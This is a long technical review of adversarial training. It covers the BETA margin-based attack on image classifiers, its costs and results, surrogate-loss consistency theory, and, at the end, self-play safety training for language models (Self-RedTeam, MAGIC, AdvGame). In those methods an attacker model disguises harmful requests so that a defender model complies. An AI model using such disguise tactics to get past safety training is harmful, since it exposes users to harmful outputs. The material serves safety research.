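The proposition holds for any classifier, but it requires finding the true maximum. BETA searches with gradient steps, which may miss that maximum, so an error may exist even when BETA finds none. When BETA does find an error, anyone can confirm it without the proposition by checking the model's answer.

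The highest-margin input is always an error if the ball contains one, but every other error in the ball solves the original problem equally well, as B and C both do. So the equivalence Robey and colleagues describe between finding the highest margin and finding a classification error holds in only one direction. A friendly search with ρ close to 0 would therefore satisfy the bound argument almost as well as BETA does, and Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 1 bounds the robust error for the same reason.

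The bound argument therefore can't determine how severe the training error should be. When C is in the ball, BETA trains on C or on an even more confident error, which is the opposite of softening the attack, so choosing between the two methods requires experiments.

The standard objective also bounds the robust error, but BETA's objective is a tighter bound, because the loss at x\* can't exceed the highest loss in the ball. The largest possible difference is

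$$\ln\frac{1 + (K-1)\,e^{M^*}}{1 + e^{M^*}}$$

where M\* is the highest margin in the ball. With ten classes this is 1.61 when M\* is 0, but only 0.05 when M\* is −5. The two objectives are therefore almost the same for images that the model already classifies safely, and they differ most for vulnerable ones.

BETA gives a tighter bound, but its objective can jump as the parameters θ change. In the standard game, the highest loss in a ball can have corners as a function of θ, but it never jumps. Suppose two inputs tie for the highest margin at M = 0. One has a single strong rival class and a loss of 0.69, while the other has nine equal rivals and a loss of 2.30. A tiny change in θ can switch which input the attack returns, and the defender's objective then jumps by 1.61.

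Danskin's theorem applies when the defender minimises the same function that the attacker maximises, so it doesn't cover BETA, where the functions differ. In general, lowering the loss at x\* while treating x\* as fixed may fail to lower BETA's objective even when x\* is unique, because x\* can move as θ changes. In standard adversarial training, the theorem justifies treating the worst point as fixed when it is unique.

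An appendix to the paper gives a smoother version of BETA-AT, which trains on the best perturbation for every wrong class. Each perturbation is weighted in proportion to e^(μM_j), where M_j is the margin that perturbation achieves. With μ = 10, two perturbations with margins of 0.2 and 0.1 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. This weighting reduces the jumps that occur when one wrong class overtakes another as the class with the largest margin.

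The appendix justifies the smoothing by calling it a lower bound on the highest margin, but the inequality points the wrong way:

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\ln\sum_{j \neq y} e^{\mu M_j} \;\ge\; \max_{j \neq y} M_j$$

If two classes each have a margin of −0.05 and μ is 10, the smoothed score on the left side is about 0.02. A positive score indicates an error, but the model is right in both cases. The mistake has little effect on the algorithm, which still attacks each class separately with the ordinary margin. Robey and colleagues give no experimental results for the smoothed version.

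### One search for each wrong class

BETA works as follows:

1. Start a separate copy of the image for each wrong class.
2. On each copy, use an optimiser such as RMSprop or Adam to raise that class's logit minus the true-class logit, returning to the ball after every step.
3. Keep the copy with the largest margin.

Separating the searches makes each objective smooth. The overall margin has a kink wherever the highest-scoring wrong class changes, and a single search that always targets that class can get stuck on one whose boundary it cannot reach within the allowed perturbation.

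They are also expensive. A ten-class problem needs nine searches, so ten steps of BETA take 90 gradient calculations per image where PGD takes ten. Adding one calculation for the training update gives these totals:

| Inner attack | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 5-step BETA | 46 | 496 | 4,996 |
| 10-step BETA | 91 | 991 | 9,991 |
| 20-step BETA | 181 | 1,981 | 19,981 |

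On CIFAR-10, training against ten-step BETA therefore takes about eight times as much computation as training against ten-step PGD. Running the nine searches in parallel saves time but not computation. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that BETA is much more resource-intensive than PGD or TRADES. All their training results are for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the method would be impractical without a way to choose a few targets.

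### BETA as a test of robustness

BETA was about as strong as AutoAttack against trained models, and 5.11 times as fast on average. Robey and colleagues ran it for 30 steps, with no restarts, on nine leading CIFAR-10 models. The models' accuracies were between 63.38% and 70.78% under BETA, and between 63.35% and 70.69% under AutoAttack. The gap on individual models was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, or 3 to 17 images in a test set of 10,000. One sentence in the paper calls BETA "roughly five times as effective as AutoAttack", which can only refer to its speed.

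The same comparison included the targeted version of APGD, a commonly used attack and one of AutoAttack's four components, also run with 30 steps and no restarts. It tied with BETA on one model and was stronger on the other eight, by up to 0.13 points. BETA's result is still impressive for a simple method with an off-the-shelf optimiser. The comparison gives no separate result for AutoAttack's cross-entropy component, so we can't tell how much of BETA's strength comes from the margin and how much from trying every class.

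The smaller networks that the researchers trained themselves provide some evidence on that question. On the best checkpoint of a PGD-trained ResNet-18, ten-step BETA lowered accuracy to 43.64%, compared with 45.91% for 40-step PGD. On the last checkpoint, PGD was the stronger attack, lowering accuracy to 39.45%, compared with 40.21% for BETA. BETA used more than twice as many gradient calculations as PGD in both cases.

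Matching AutoAttack also doesn't guarantee a correct measurement. RobustBench lists a model called MeanSparse with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under the best known attack, which works around a component of the model that disrupts gradients. This 2.18-point difference is more than ten times the largest gap between BETA and AutoAttack on the nine models. Those nine have no known problem of this kind, and an attack's objective usually matters less on models without it than on models like GAIRAT.

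### BETA as a defence

The ResNet-18 experiment in which FGSM training collapsed also covered BETA-AT, TRADES and MART. The table again gives percentages of test images classified correctly. "Lowest" is the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks: FGSM, PGD with 10 steps, PGD with 40 steps, BETA with 10 steps, and APGD.

| Training method | No attack, best | APGD, best | APGD, last | Lowest, best | Lowest, last |
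|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | 83.71 | 44.36 | 42.62 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| TRADES | 81.64 | 43.34 | 41.33 | 43.34 | 40.97 |
| MART | 78.80 | 45.00 | 42.90 | 44.81 | 41.12 |
| 5-step BETA | 87.02 | 41.44 | 41.02 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| 10-step BETA | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| 20-step BETA | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

BETA's clearest advantage is at the last checkpoint. Under APGD, the ten-step version is 1.5 points ahead of PGD training and the 20-step version is 2.6 points ahead. APGD understates the difference, because plain PGD found errors in the final PGD-trained checkpoint that APGD missed. Using each model's lowest result across the attacks, the leads are 4.7 and 5.8 points.

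Most of that advantage disappears at the best checkpoint. Ten-step BETA and ten-step PGD differ by only 0.04 points under APGD. Twenty-step BETA is 0.9 points ahead of PGD but only 0.3 ahead of MART, and it takes about sixteen times as much computation as PGD training. A defender who keeps the best checkpoint of a PGD run gets nearly the same robustness with much less computation. BETA mainly removes the need to choose a checkpoint, which would matter most to someone who can't set aside data for that choice.

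Ten-step BETA does keep 1.7 points more accuracy on unaltered images than PGD training, so it is ahead on the two measures combined. Some of this benefit could come from an incomplete search. Going from 5 to 20 steps lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 4.9 points and raises accuracy under APGD by 3.8, so the search may still be far from the highest margin after five or ten steps. That would make it a weaker training attack, and weaker attacks generally leave models more accurate on unaltered images. The experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of BETA's objective.

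Each result is a single figure with no measure of variation between runs, and the table of trained models doesn't include accuracy under the full AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD and a well-chosen weight decay, and it kept 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is a harder test than APGD alone. None of the BETA-trained models reached that accuracy even under APGD. The training recipes differ in other ways, so BETA might gain just as much from better settings, but the choice of settings apparently matters more here than the choice of inner objective.

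### Does the wrong objective cause robust overfitting?

Robey and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting is "an artifact of the use of improper surrogates". In their results, BETA training greatly reduced robust overfitting but did not eliminate it. Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 6.8 points for the PGD-trained model, 0.3 for the ten-step BETA model and 1.3 for the 20-step BETA model. The 20-step model's accuracy under BETA itself fell by 1.0 point.

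Weight perturbation and temporal ensembling also prevent most of the decline, though both still use an inner attack that maximises a surrogate loss. This is evidence against the surrogate objective being the cause of robust overfitting. The objective could still be one cause among several, but the success of BETA-AT doesn't establish that, because BETA also runs nine searches for every image and keeps the best.

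Two further training runs, neither of which Robey and colleagues report, would help to separate these changes. One would aim a cross-entropy attack at each wrong class in turn and keep the strongest result, which would test the extra searches without the margin. The other would maximise the margin in a single search, with the same amount of computation as PGD. A two-class dataset would provide a cleaner test. Cross-entropy and the margin have the same maximisers there, so if standard adversarial training still overfitted, a mismatch between them could not be the reason.

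### Earlier attacks on the margin

BETA is similar to an attack that Gowal and colleagues proposed in 2019, which also maximises the logit difference for each wrong class in turn. Robey and colleagues say their contributions are the use of such an attack in training and a theorem that covers nonlinear models, whereas the earlier theorem covers only linear functions.

In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) wanted the benefit of trying many classes without the extra computation. They attributed missed errors to the path the search takes. The first few steps may lead towards one wrong class when the nearest boundary belongs to another, and the search then gets stuck. This can happen even if the highest-loss point in the ball is an adversarial example, so their objection differs from that of Robey and colleagues.

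Their guided attack makes one search and maximises

$$\max_{j \neq y} p_j(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda\,\|p(x') - p(x)\|_2^2$$

The first two terms are a margin between probabilities, and the last term measures how far the whole set of probabilities has moved from its values on the unaltered image. The weight λ falls steadily to zero, so the last term affects the early steps but not the final objective.

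The extra term gives more weight to classes whose probability has already started to rise. Suppose the model's probabilities start at 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and the first steps change them to 0.50, 0.22 and 0.28. The third class has gained 0.08 and the second 0.02, so the term gives the third class's gradient four times as much weight. Sriramanan and colleagues compare the effect to momentum because it keeps the search moving towards the class it has started to approach.

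Sriramanan and colleagues report that changing the attack in this way brought significant gains when the inner attack had one step, but only a marginal improvement when it had many. A single step depends entirely on the initial direction, whereas a longer search can correct a poor start. Their single-step defence also penalises differences between the model's outputs on altered and unaltered images, so the gains can't all be attributed to the attack. The marginal improvement in multi-step training is consistent with the similar results for BETA and PGD at the best checkpoint.

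Mianjy and Arora took the lower-bound idea in another direction for problems with two classes. Robey and colleagues report that their attacker maximises a "reflected" cross-entropy loss, and that they obtained better robustness and a proof of convergence. With two classes, the ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^M), and reflecting it through the origin gives

$$-\ln\big(1 + e^{-M}\big) = \ln p_{\text{wrong}}$$

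The reflected loss is therefore the logarithm of the wrong class's probability. It is never positive, so it never exceeds the classification error. Maximising it is the same as running a targeted attack on the only wrong class.

Both the ordinary and the reflected loss rise with M, so with two classes they have the same maximisers, but their gradients differ in size. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.999, the ordinary loss rises with M at a rate of 0.001 and the reflected loss at a rate of 0.999. An attack that uses the size of the gradient would barely move with the ordinary loss but make good progress with the reflected loss. PGD for the L-infinity ball uses only the gradient's signs, which are the same for both losses unless a gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Any advantage of the reflected loss in two-class problems therefore comes from an easier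 search.

### The argument since 2023

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis released online in September 2025, devotes its third chapter to the non-zero-sum argument. It lists two tables for that chapter with the same captions as in the paper, one on the performance of the trained models and one comparing BETA with AutoAttack. The first author therefore stood by the argument, but the thesis isn't an independent test of it.

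In 2026, an AI system also proposed the margin for the inner attack. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 140 tasks in which AI agents have to invent better machine-learning methods. In one task, the agent may change the inner attack and training loss of an adversarial defence, but not the networks, data or final attacks. It gets the code for PGD training, TRADES, MART and a version of TRADES with weight perturbation, and has to outperform them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

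GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, proposed an inner attack that maximises the sum of cross-entropy and a margin term:

$$\ell\big(f(x'), y\big) + \ln\big(1 + e^{M}\big)$$

It also changed the training loss, adding a penalty on small margins and giving more weight to images the model classifies with low confidence. The expert reviewers called this the most distinctive of the five agents' methods and noted that only GPT-5.4 had explicitly considered the logit margin.

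The new margin term is the cross-entropy the model would have if the true class and its strongest rival were the only two classes. It favours errors, but not always enough for the search to choose one. In the three-class example, the sum is 1.57 at the correctly classified point and 1.68 at the error, so an exact search would now find an error. In the ten-class example, the sum is 2.85 at A and 1.60 at B, so the search would still choose A. The margin term would need about nine times as much weight for the search to choose B. BETA avoids the problem by leaving cross-entropy out of the attack.

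The published scores are of little use for judging how well this attack worked. Lyu and colleagues use a scale on which the worst human-designed baseline gets 0 and the best gets 50 on each measure. Over the eight tasks in the benchmark's trustworthy-learning area, which also covers privacy and the removal of learned information, GPT-5.4 averaged 39.4. This was the highest average of the five agents, but below the best human methods' 45.6.

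On the adversarial-training task, another agent, Qwen 3.6 Plus, got the best results on both CIFAR datasets. Its inner attack maximised the difference between the model's outputs on altered and unaltered images, as TRADES does, and its training loss gave more weight to vulnerable images. The same method did worst of the five on MNIST. Since each agent changed the attack and the training loss together, the ranking doesn't show which inner objective was best.

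## Surrogate-loss theory: when lowering the loss lowers robust error

A defender who lowers a surrogate loss hopes that the robust error will fall with it. For a single input, a worst-case cross-entropy below ln 2 guarantees that no allowed perturbation causes an error. But if the classes overlap, so that similar inputs sometimes have different labels, no model can get the average loss down to zero. The defender then needs a guarantee that a model whose surrogate loss is close to the lowest possible value also has a robust error close to its lowest possible value. Most common losses give this guarantee when there is no attacker, but no convex loss gives it for all data when there is one.

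Most of the theory covers two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The model computes one score f(x) and answers +1 if the score is positive. The loss is φ(y f(x)). The product y f(x) is positive when the model is right, and it equals −M, where M is the negative margin. Cross-entropy is φ(t) = ln(1 + e^(−t)), and the hinge loss, also common, is φ(t) = max(0, 1 − t). Both are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph.

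### Consistency and calibration

A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, every sequence of models whose average surrogate loss approaches its minimum also has a classification error that approaches its minimum. Calibration is the same requirement at a single input, where the label is +1 with some probability η. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) reviews the classical results for ordinary classification. The two properties are equivalent for continuous losses of this form, and a convex loss differentiable at zero has both exactly when its slope there is negative.

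The reason is short. At an input with label probability η, the expected loss for a score α is

$$C(\eta, \alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

The slope of the expected loss at α = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If η is above 1/2 and φ′(0) is negative, the expected loss falls as the score rises above 0, so the best score is positive and the model gives the more likely answer. With cross-entropy and η = 0.7, the best score is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If η is 1/2, the best score for a convex loss is 0, but this does no harm because either answer is wrong half the time.

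The adversarial versions of these definitions replace φ with the highest loss in the perturbation ball, and the ordinary error with the robust error. The loss at one input depends on the scores of its neighbours, so the defender can no longer choose the best score for each input separately. Calibration is still necessary for consistency but may not be sufficient.

### Why convex losses fail

Meunier and colleagues proved that no convex loss is calibrated in the adversarial setting, and therefore none is consistent. Their proof uses the harmless case above, an input x whose two labels are equally likely. Convexity gives

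$$\tfrac{1}{2}\phi(\alpha) + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi(-\alpha) \;\ge\; \phi(0)$$

so no score does better than 0. Now let the model give x a score of −1/n and every other point a score of 1/n. As n grows, all the scores shrink towards 0 and the worst-case loss approaches its minimum, φ(0). But the ball around x always contains both a positive and a negative score, so the attacker can force an error whichever label is correct. The robust error is 1 for every n, whereas a model that gave the same answer throughout the ball would have an error of 1/2.

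The same failure occurs with a simple threshold, so it does not require a contrived-looking model with one odd point. Suppose the input is a single number and the two classes are equally common. Inputs from class −1 are normally distributed with mean −1, and inputs from class +1 with mean +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker may move any input by up to 1.5.

The attacker can move every input of class +1 down by 1 and every input of class −1 up by 1. Both classes then have the same distribution, and any classifier is wrong half the time. The robust error therefore can't be below 50%, which is the robust error of a model that always predicts +1. By the same argument and the inequality above, the average worst-case cross-entropy can't be below ln 2, or about 0.693.

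A threshold model, by comparison, answers +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. An attacker can make it misclassify any class +1 input below 1.5, or 69.1% of that class, and the other class is symmetric. The table gives each model's average worst-case loss for different score sizes. The last column uses the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1, a non-convex loss that appears in the next subsection.

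| Model | Size of score | Robust error | Cross-entropy | ρ-margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 1 | 69.1% | 1.005 | 0.691 |
| Threshold at 0 | 0.1 | 69.1% | 0.714 | 0.969 |
| Threshold at 0 | 0.01 | 69.1% | 0.695 | 0.997 |
| Always +1 | 1 | 50% | 0.813 | 0.500 |
| Always +1 | 0.01 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.995 |

As the threshold model's scores shrink, its cross-entropy approaches the minimum of 0.693, but its robust error stays 19.1 points above the best possible. A defender who moved from the fourth row to the third would lower the loss from 0.813 to 0.695 but raise the robust error from 50% to 69.1%.

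For scores of any given size, though, the constant model has the lower cross-entropy, so the loss doesn't favour the worse model. The difference in loss between the two models just shrinks to zero as the scores approach zero. The theorem therefore removes a guarantee, but it doesn't establish whether a real training run would end up at the worse model.

### Losses that work

The remedy is a loss that makes indecision expensive. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that a continuous, non-negative loss that never rises with the score and tends to zero is adversarially consistent if and only if

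$$\inf_{\alpha}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\phi(\alpha) + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi(-\alpha) \;<\; \phi(0)$$

When the labels are evenly split, committing to either answer must then give a lower average loss than a score of zero. Models that approach the minimum loss must keep nearly all their scores away from zero at the points that matter to the attacker, which rules out the failure above.

Meunier and colleagues had already proposed a family with this property, the shifted odd losses. An example is the sigmoid function moved to the right by τ:

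$$\phi(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,t-\tau}}, \qquad \tau > 0$$

With τ = 1, the loss at a score of zero is 0.73 for either label, while a large positive or negative score gives a loss of 0 for one label and 1 for the other, an average of 0.5. Without the shift, the average is 0.5 for every score, including zero, so the ordinary sigmoid fails even though it isn't convex. Meunier and colleagues proved that shifted odd losses are calibrated but could not prove that they are consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed later proved consistency.

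The ρ-margin loss also meets the condition:

$$\phi_\rho(t) = \min\big(1,\; \max(0,\; 1 - t/\rho)\big)$$

The ρ-margin loss is 1 for any wrong answer, falls linearly to 0 as a correct score rises from 0 to ρ, and stays at 0 for higher scores. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the gap between a model's robust error and the lowest possible robust error is at most the gap between its average worst-case ρ-margin loss and the lowest possible value of that average. In the table, the threshold model with scores of size 1 reaches this limit, since both gaps are 0.191.

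These losses are harder to optimise because they resemble the classification error, including its flat parts. If the model gives an input a score of 5 in the wrong direction, cross-entropy has a slope of about 0.99, while the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1 has a slope of about 0.0025. The ρ-margin loss has zero slope for wrong answers. At the start of adversarial training most balls contain an error, so a defender using the ρ-margin loss would get almost no gradient from them. Meunier and colleagues say that convexity makes optimisation faster, but they have no experiments showing how much faster. Convexity helps only partly with a deep network, because a loss that is convex in the score is generally not convex in the network's parameters.

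### The dispute over definitions

The early papers in this area contradict one another, partly because they define the same terms differently. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) studies linear models and finds that no convex loss is calibrated for them. It attributes this to convex losses favouring predictions close to the decision boundary when the labels are about evenly split, since an attacker can easily push those inputs across the boundary. It recommends non-convex losses for which φ(t) + φ(−t) never rises as t moves away from zero, and concludes that the calibrated losses in this group are also consistent.

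Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, showed that the claim about consistency is false. They constructed data on a disc where a known line separates the classes, then flipped each label with a carefully chosen probability that differs between the two sides. The known line remains the most robust linear classifier, but minimising any continuous loss of the form φ(y f(x)) leads to a different one, even when training uses the highest loss in the ball.

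Awasthi and colleagues accept the earlier calibration results except for their definition of calibration. Bao and colleagues compared a model's expected loss at an input with the lowest value achievable at any input, while the usual definition compares it with the lowest value achievable at that same input. The difference matters for linear models whose boundary must pass through the origin. If an input is closer to the origin than the attacker's limit, no such model can classify it robustly, so none can match the lowest loss achievable at easier inputs.

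Meunier and colleagues also objected to how both papers treat a score of exactly zero. Bao and colleagues and Awasthi and colleagues count it as an error for both labels, whereas Meunier and colleagues assign it to one class. Suppose all the data sit at one point with evenly split labels. A convex loss is then lowest at a score of zero, which has an error of 1 under the stricter rule, while any other score has an error of 1/2. Under that rule, no convex loss would be consistent even without an attacker, which contradicts the classical results. The objection is sound, but convex losses are still inconsistent under attack, because none of the scores in the threshold example is zero.

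The choice of models also explains why two results on consistency appear to contradict each other. Awasthi and colleagues state in their abstract that no continuous surrogate is consistent without assumptions about the data, yet Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the ρ-margin loss is consistent without them. The theorems by Awasthi and colleagues that rule out consistency concern linear models, while Frank and Niles-Weed allow practically any function. The best linear model may have to accept errors in some places to avoid them in others, and a surrogate can weight those errors differently from the robust error. An unrestricted function does not face that compromise. Deep networks are far more flexible than linear models but still restricted, so neither result settles whether a surrogate is consistent for them.

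*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) continues the work on restricted families of models. It studies bounds, valid for every data distribution, on how far a model's robust error can be from the best in its family, given how far its surrogate loss is from the best. For a broad class of families, it proves that no useful bound of this kind exists for worst-case convex losses or for symmetric losses such as the sigmoid.

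### When convex losses are safe

These impossibility results require only one bad distribution, so they reveal little about how common such distributions are. Frank (2024) showed in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that, for a two-class distribution with a probability density, common convex losses such as cross-entropy are adversarially consistent if and only if the classifier with the lowest robust error is essentially unique.

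"Essentially" here means that two best classifiers count as the same if every classifier that matches them wherever they agree is also a best one. In the bell-curve example, "always +1" and "always −1" both have the lowest robust error, 50%. They never agree, so every classifier meets the matching condition, including the threshold model, whose robust error is 69.1%. The two constant models therefore count as different, and cross-entropy is not consistent for these data.

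For two bell curves of equal width, the best classifier is unique exactly when the attacker's limit is less than half the distance between the centres, which means a limit below 1 in the example. With a limit of 0.8, the threshold model is the unique best, with a robust error of 42.1%, and models that approach the lowest cross-entropy also approach that error. If the curves share a centre but have different widths, convex losses are safe for every limit. They are also safe whenever the two classes are more than twice the limit apart, because some classifier then has no robust errors. On some distributions, however, convex losses fail for any limit above zero, even though the best classifier without an attacker is unique. Frank describes the general conditions for uniqueness as an open problem, particularly for inputs with more than one dimension.

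In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) calls the cases where convex losses fail "rather atypical" and derives how quickly robust error must fall in other cases. If some classifier has no robust errors, a model's robust error is at most its average worst-case loss divided by φ(0). For cross-entropy, φ(0) is ln 2, which gives the same limit that applied to Mądry and colleagues' networks.

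With noisy labels the guarantee is weaker. In one of Frank's examples, the inputs lie in two separate intervals, 75% of the labels match the interval, and the attacker cannot move an input past the middle of the gap, so the best possible robust error is 25%. Putting cross-entropy into Frank's general bound gives a factor of about 20, so a loss within 0.001 of its minimum guarantees a robust error within about 2 percentage points of the best. The bell curves also have a bound, but it gets worse as the attacker's limit approaches half the distance between the centres, where it fails.

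For photographs, the condition depends on whether an attacker can make a substantial share of two classes indistinguishable. With changes of 8/255, a person can still tell a bird from a deer, so this is probably rare on CIFAR-10, although none of these papers measures it. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that badly chosen surrogates may explain why robust accuracy is so much lower than ordinary accuracy. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained is evidence against this, because its loss under attack was very low on the training images but its robustness did not carry over to new ones.

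### Comparing models that are far from the best

Consistency concerns models whose loss approaches the minimum. A defender usually chooses between imperfect models, and even a consistent loss can rank them wrongly. In the table, the constant model with scores of 0.01 has a lower robust error than the threshold model with scores of 1, but a higher ρ-margin loss (0.995 against 0.691).

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, proved that the only loss that always ranks models by their robust error is the classification error, up to multiplying it by a positive constant or adding a constant for each label. They also proved that for cross-entropy, the margin and the DLR loss, a model with a robust error close to 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than a model with zero robust error. Their results cover both the usual perturbation ball and attackers who may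 change some inputs more than others within an average limit.

Such a reversal can happen with only two classes. Suppose one model is wrong at the worst point of 99% of the balls, with a loss of 0.695 each time, and has almost no loss on the rest. Its average worst-case loss is 0.688. Another model is barely right everywhere, with a worst-case loss of 0.690 in every ball. The first model has the lower average loss, even though it is vulnerable on 99% of inputs. With ten classes the gap can be much wider. In the earlier example, the error at B has a loss of only 0.80, while the correct answer at A has a loss of 2.21.

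Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which one network had the lower cross-entropy and the other had the lower classification error. They estimated both quantities with attacks, which can miss the true worst case. Their theorem sets a standard that no loss usable by a gradient method would meet, so it is not evidence against cross-entropy in particular. It does support the usual practice of comparing finished models by their errors under attack.

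### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

In the consistency theorems, the attacker raises and the defender lowers the same function, φ(y f(x′)), so the theorems do not directly test the proposal that the two should optimise different functions. With two classes, the two attack objectives are also nearly interchangeable, because the highest loss and the highest margin occur at the same point. BETA is then the same problem as standard adversarial training and fails on the bell curves in the same way, so changing the attacker's objective from cross-entropy to the margin would not help. Changing the defender's loss to the ρ-margin loss would restore consistency.

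Robey and colleagues' argument concerns three or more classes, so the two-class theorems neither prove nor refute it.

The friendly rule does behave differently with two classes, because it looks for a mild error rather than the worst point. Zhang and colleagues prove that their loss bounds the robust error, but this does not make it consistent. In the bell-curve example with a limit of 1.5, if the threshold model's score rises steeply but continuously from −3 to 3 around zero and ρ = 0.1, nearly all the vulnerable balls contain an error that only just qualifies, with a loss of 0.74. The model's average friendly loss is then about 0.54, lower than the best constant model's 0.693. Standard adversarial training would rank the constant model higher, because the threshold model's average highest loss is about 2.1.

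In this example, minimising the friendly objective selects a model with a robust error of 69.1% over a constant model with 50%. The selected model is more accurate on unaltered inputs, at 84% against 50%. Pang and colleagues' matched test on CIFAR-10 showed a much smaller trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered inputs, in the same direction.

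## Language models: zero-sum and non-zero-sum safety training

The dispute over attack and defence also arises in safety training for chatbots. One language model, the attacker, rewrites requests to make a second model, the defender, handle them badly, and the defender learns to handle them well. Text has no perturbation ball, so the attacker is usually limited to rewrites that keep the request's original meaning. There is also no true label from which to compute a loss, so a third model, the judge, assesses the answers. The defender can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, so it can't win by refusing everything.

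Both players learn by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce text that earned a high reward. The designer has to specify a reward for each player, and so must decide whether the attacker's reward should be the exact opposite of the defender's.

### Self-RedTeam's zero-sum game

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, chose exact opposition. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single model for both roles. As attacker, the model gets a seed request and reasons privately about how to disguise it. As defender, it sees only the disguised version and answers. Half of the seeds are harmful, and the attacker tries to make them look innocent. The other half are benign, and the attacker tries to make them look suspicious. In its ideal form, the game is

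$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(a, d)\,\right]$$

where π_A and π_D are the two players' strategies, a is the attacker's prompt, d is the defender's answer and r is a score between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0.

The theorem states that the defender answers every prompt safely at any Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Suppose that some prompt gets an unsafe answer at equilibrium. An attacker who always sent that prompt would give the defender a score of −1, so the defender's average can't be higher than −1. But Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal scores zero, because it is safe but unhelpful. The defender could therefore score higher by refusing everything, which can't be true at an equilibrium. The proof works for any refusal score above −1.

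The proof treats the answer to each prompt as fixed, whereas a language model normally samples its answer at random. Suppose the defender answers one prompt harmfully half the time, scoring −1, and safely and very helpfully the other half, scoring +1, for an average of 0. If the attacker has another prompt on which the defender can't score above 0, the attacker gains nothing by switching to the first prompt, so the harmful answers can persist at equilibrium.

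The theorem also differs from the method in that the real rewards don't add up to zero. They include bonuses for using the right format and, for the attacker, for preserving the seed's intent. Liu and colleagues reinterpret these bonuses as limits on the allowed strategies and say that the theorem then applies unchanged. But one of those limits is that the defender must not refuse benign requests, and the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything. A defender that refuses only harmful requests could replace it, but the proof would then have to assume that the defender can tell harmful requests from benign ones, which the attacker tries to prevent.

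### MAGIC and the order of moves

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, closed the first gap by taking account of the order of play. The attacker moves first and the defender sees the prompt before answering, so they use a stricter idea, subgame-perfect equilibrium. The defender must give its best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends:

$$\pi_D^*(\cdot \mid a) \in \arg\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid a)}\left[\,r_D(a, d)\,\right] \quad \text{for every } a$$

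The theorem assumes that every prompt has some fallback answer, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least 0. Under this assumption, the defender never gives an answer with a negative reward, because the fallback has a higher reward.

This argument doesn't depend on the attacker's reward. The guarantee would hold even if the attacker were rewarded for something quite different from the defender's failure, so making the game non-zero-sum doesn't remove it. Self-RedTeam's theorem does require the attacker to oppose the defender, because only the threat of attack forces the defender to answer well on prompts that the attacker rarely uses.

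In practice, training doesn't exactly reach either equilibrium, so the choice of attacker's reward matters mainly because it affects which prompts the defender sees and therefore what it learns.

### AdvGame's objection

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a zero-sum objective makes the attacker's task too easy. The paper's judge prefers helpful compliance on benign requests and deflection on harmful ones, where deflection means offering safe, related information. Gibberish is neither, so if the attacker's preferences were the reverse of the defender's, the attacker could win by provoking gibberish, and the defender would learn little about disguised requests.

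Their method, AdvGame, swaps the criteria instead of reversing them:

| Seed request | Defender wants | Attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflection | Compliance |
| Benign | Compliance | Deflection |

The attacker now has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The attacker and defender optimise different quantities, as in BETA, but here they do so because some bad answers are useless to both.

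A round of training works as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a seed request, and the judge checks whether each keeps the original meaning.
2. The defender writes two answers to each faithful version. The judge picks the better of each pair by the defender's criterion, and the defender trains on that preference.
3. The judge compares the winning answers to the two versions by the attacker's criterion, and the attacker trains on that preference. A faithful version always beats an unfaithful one.

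The players learn from these comparisons by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

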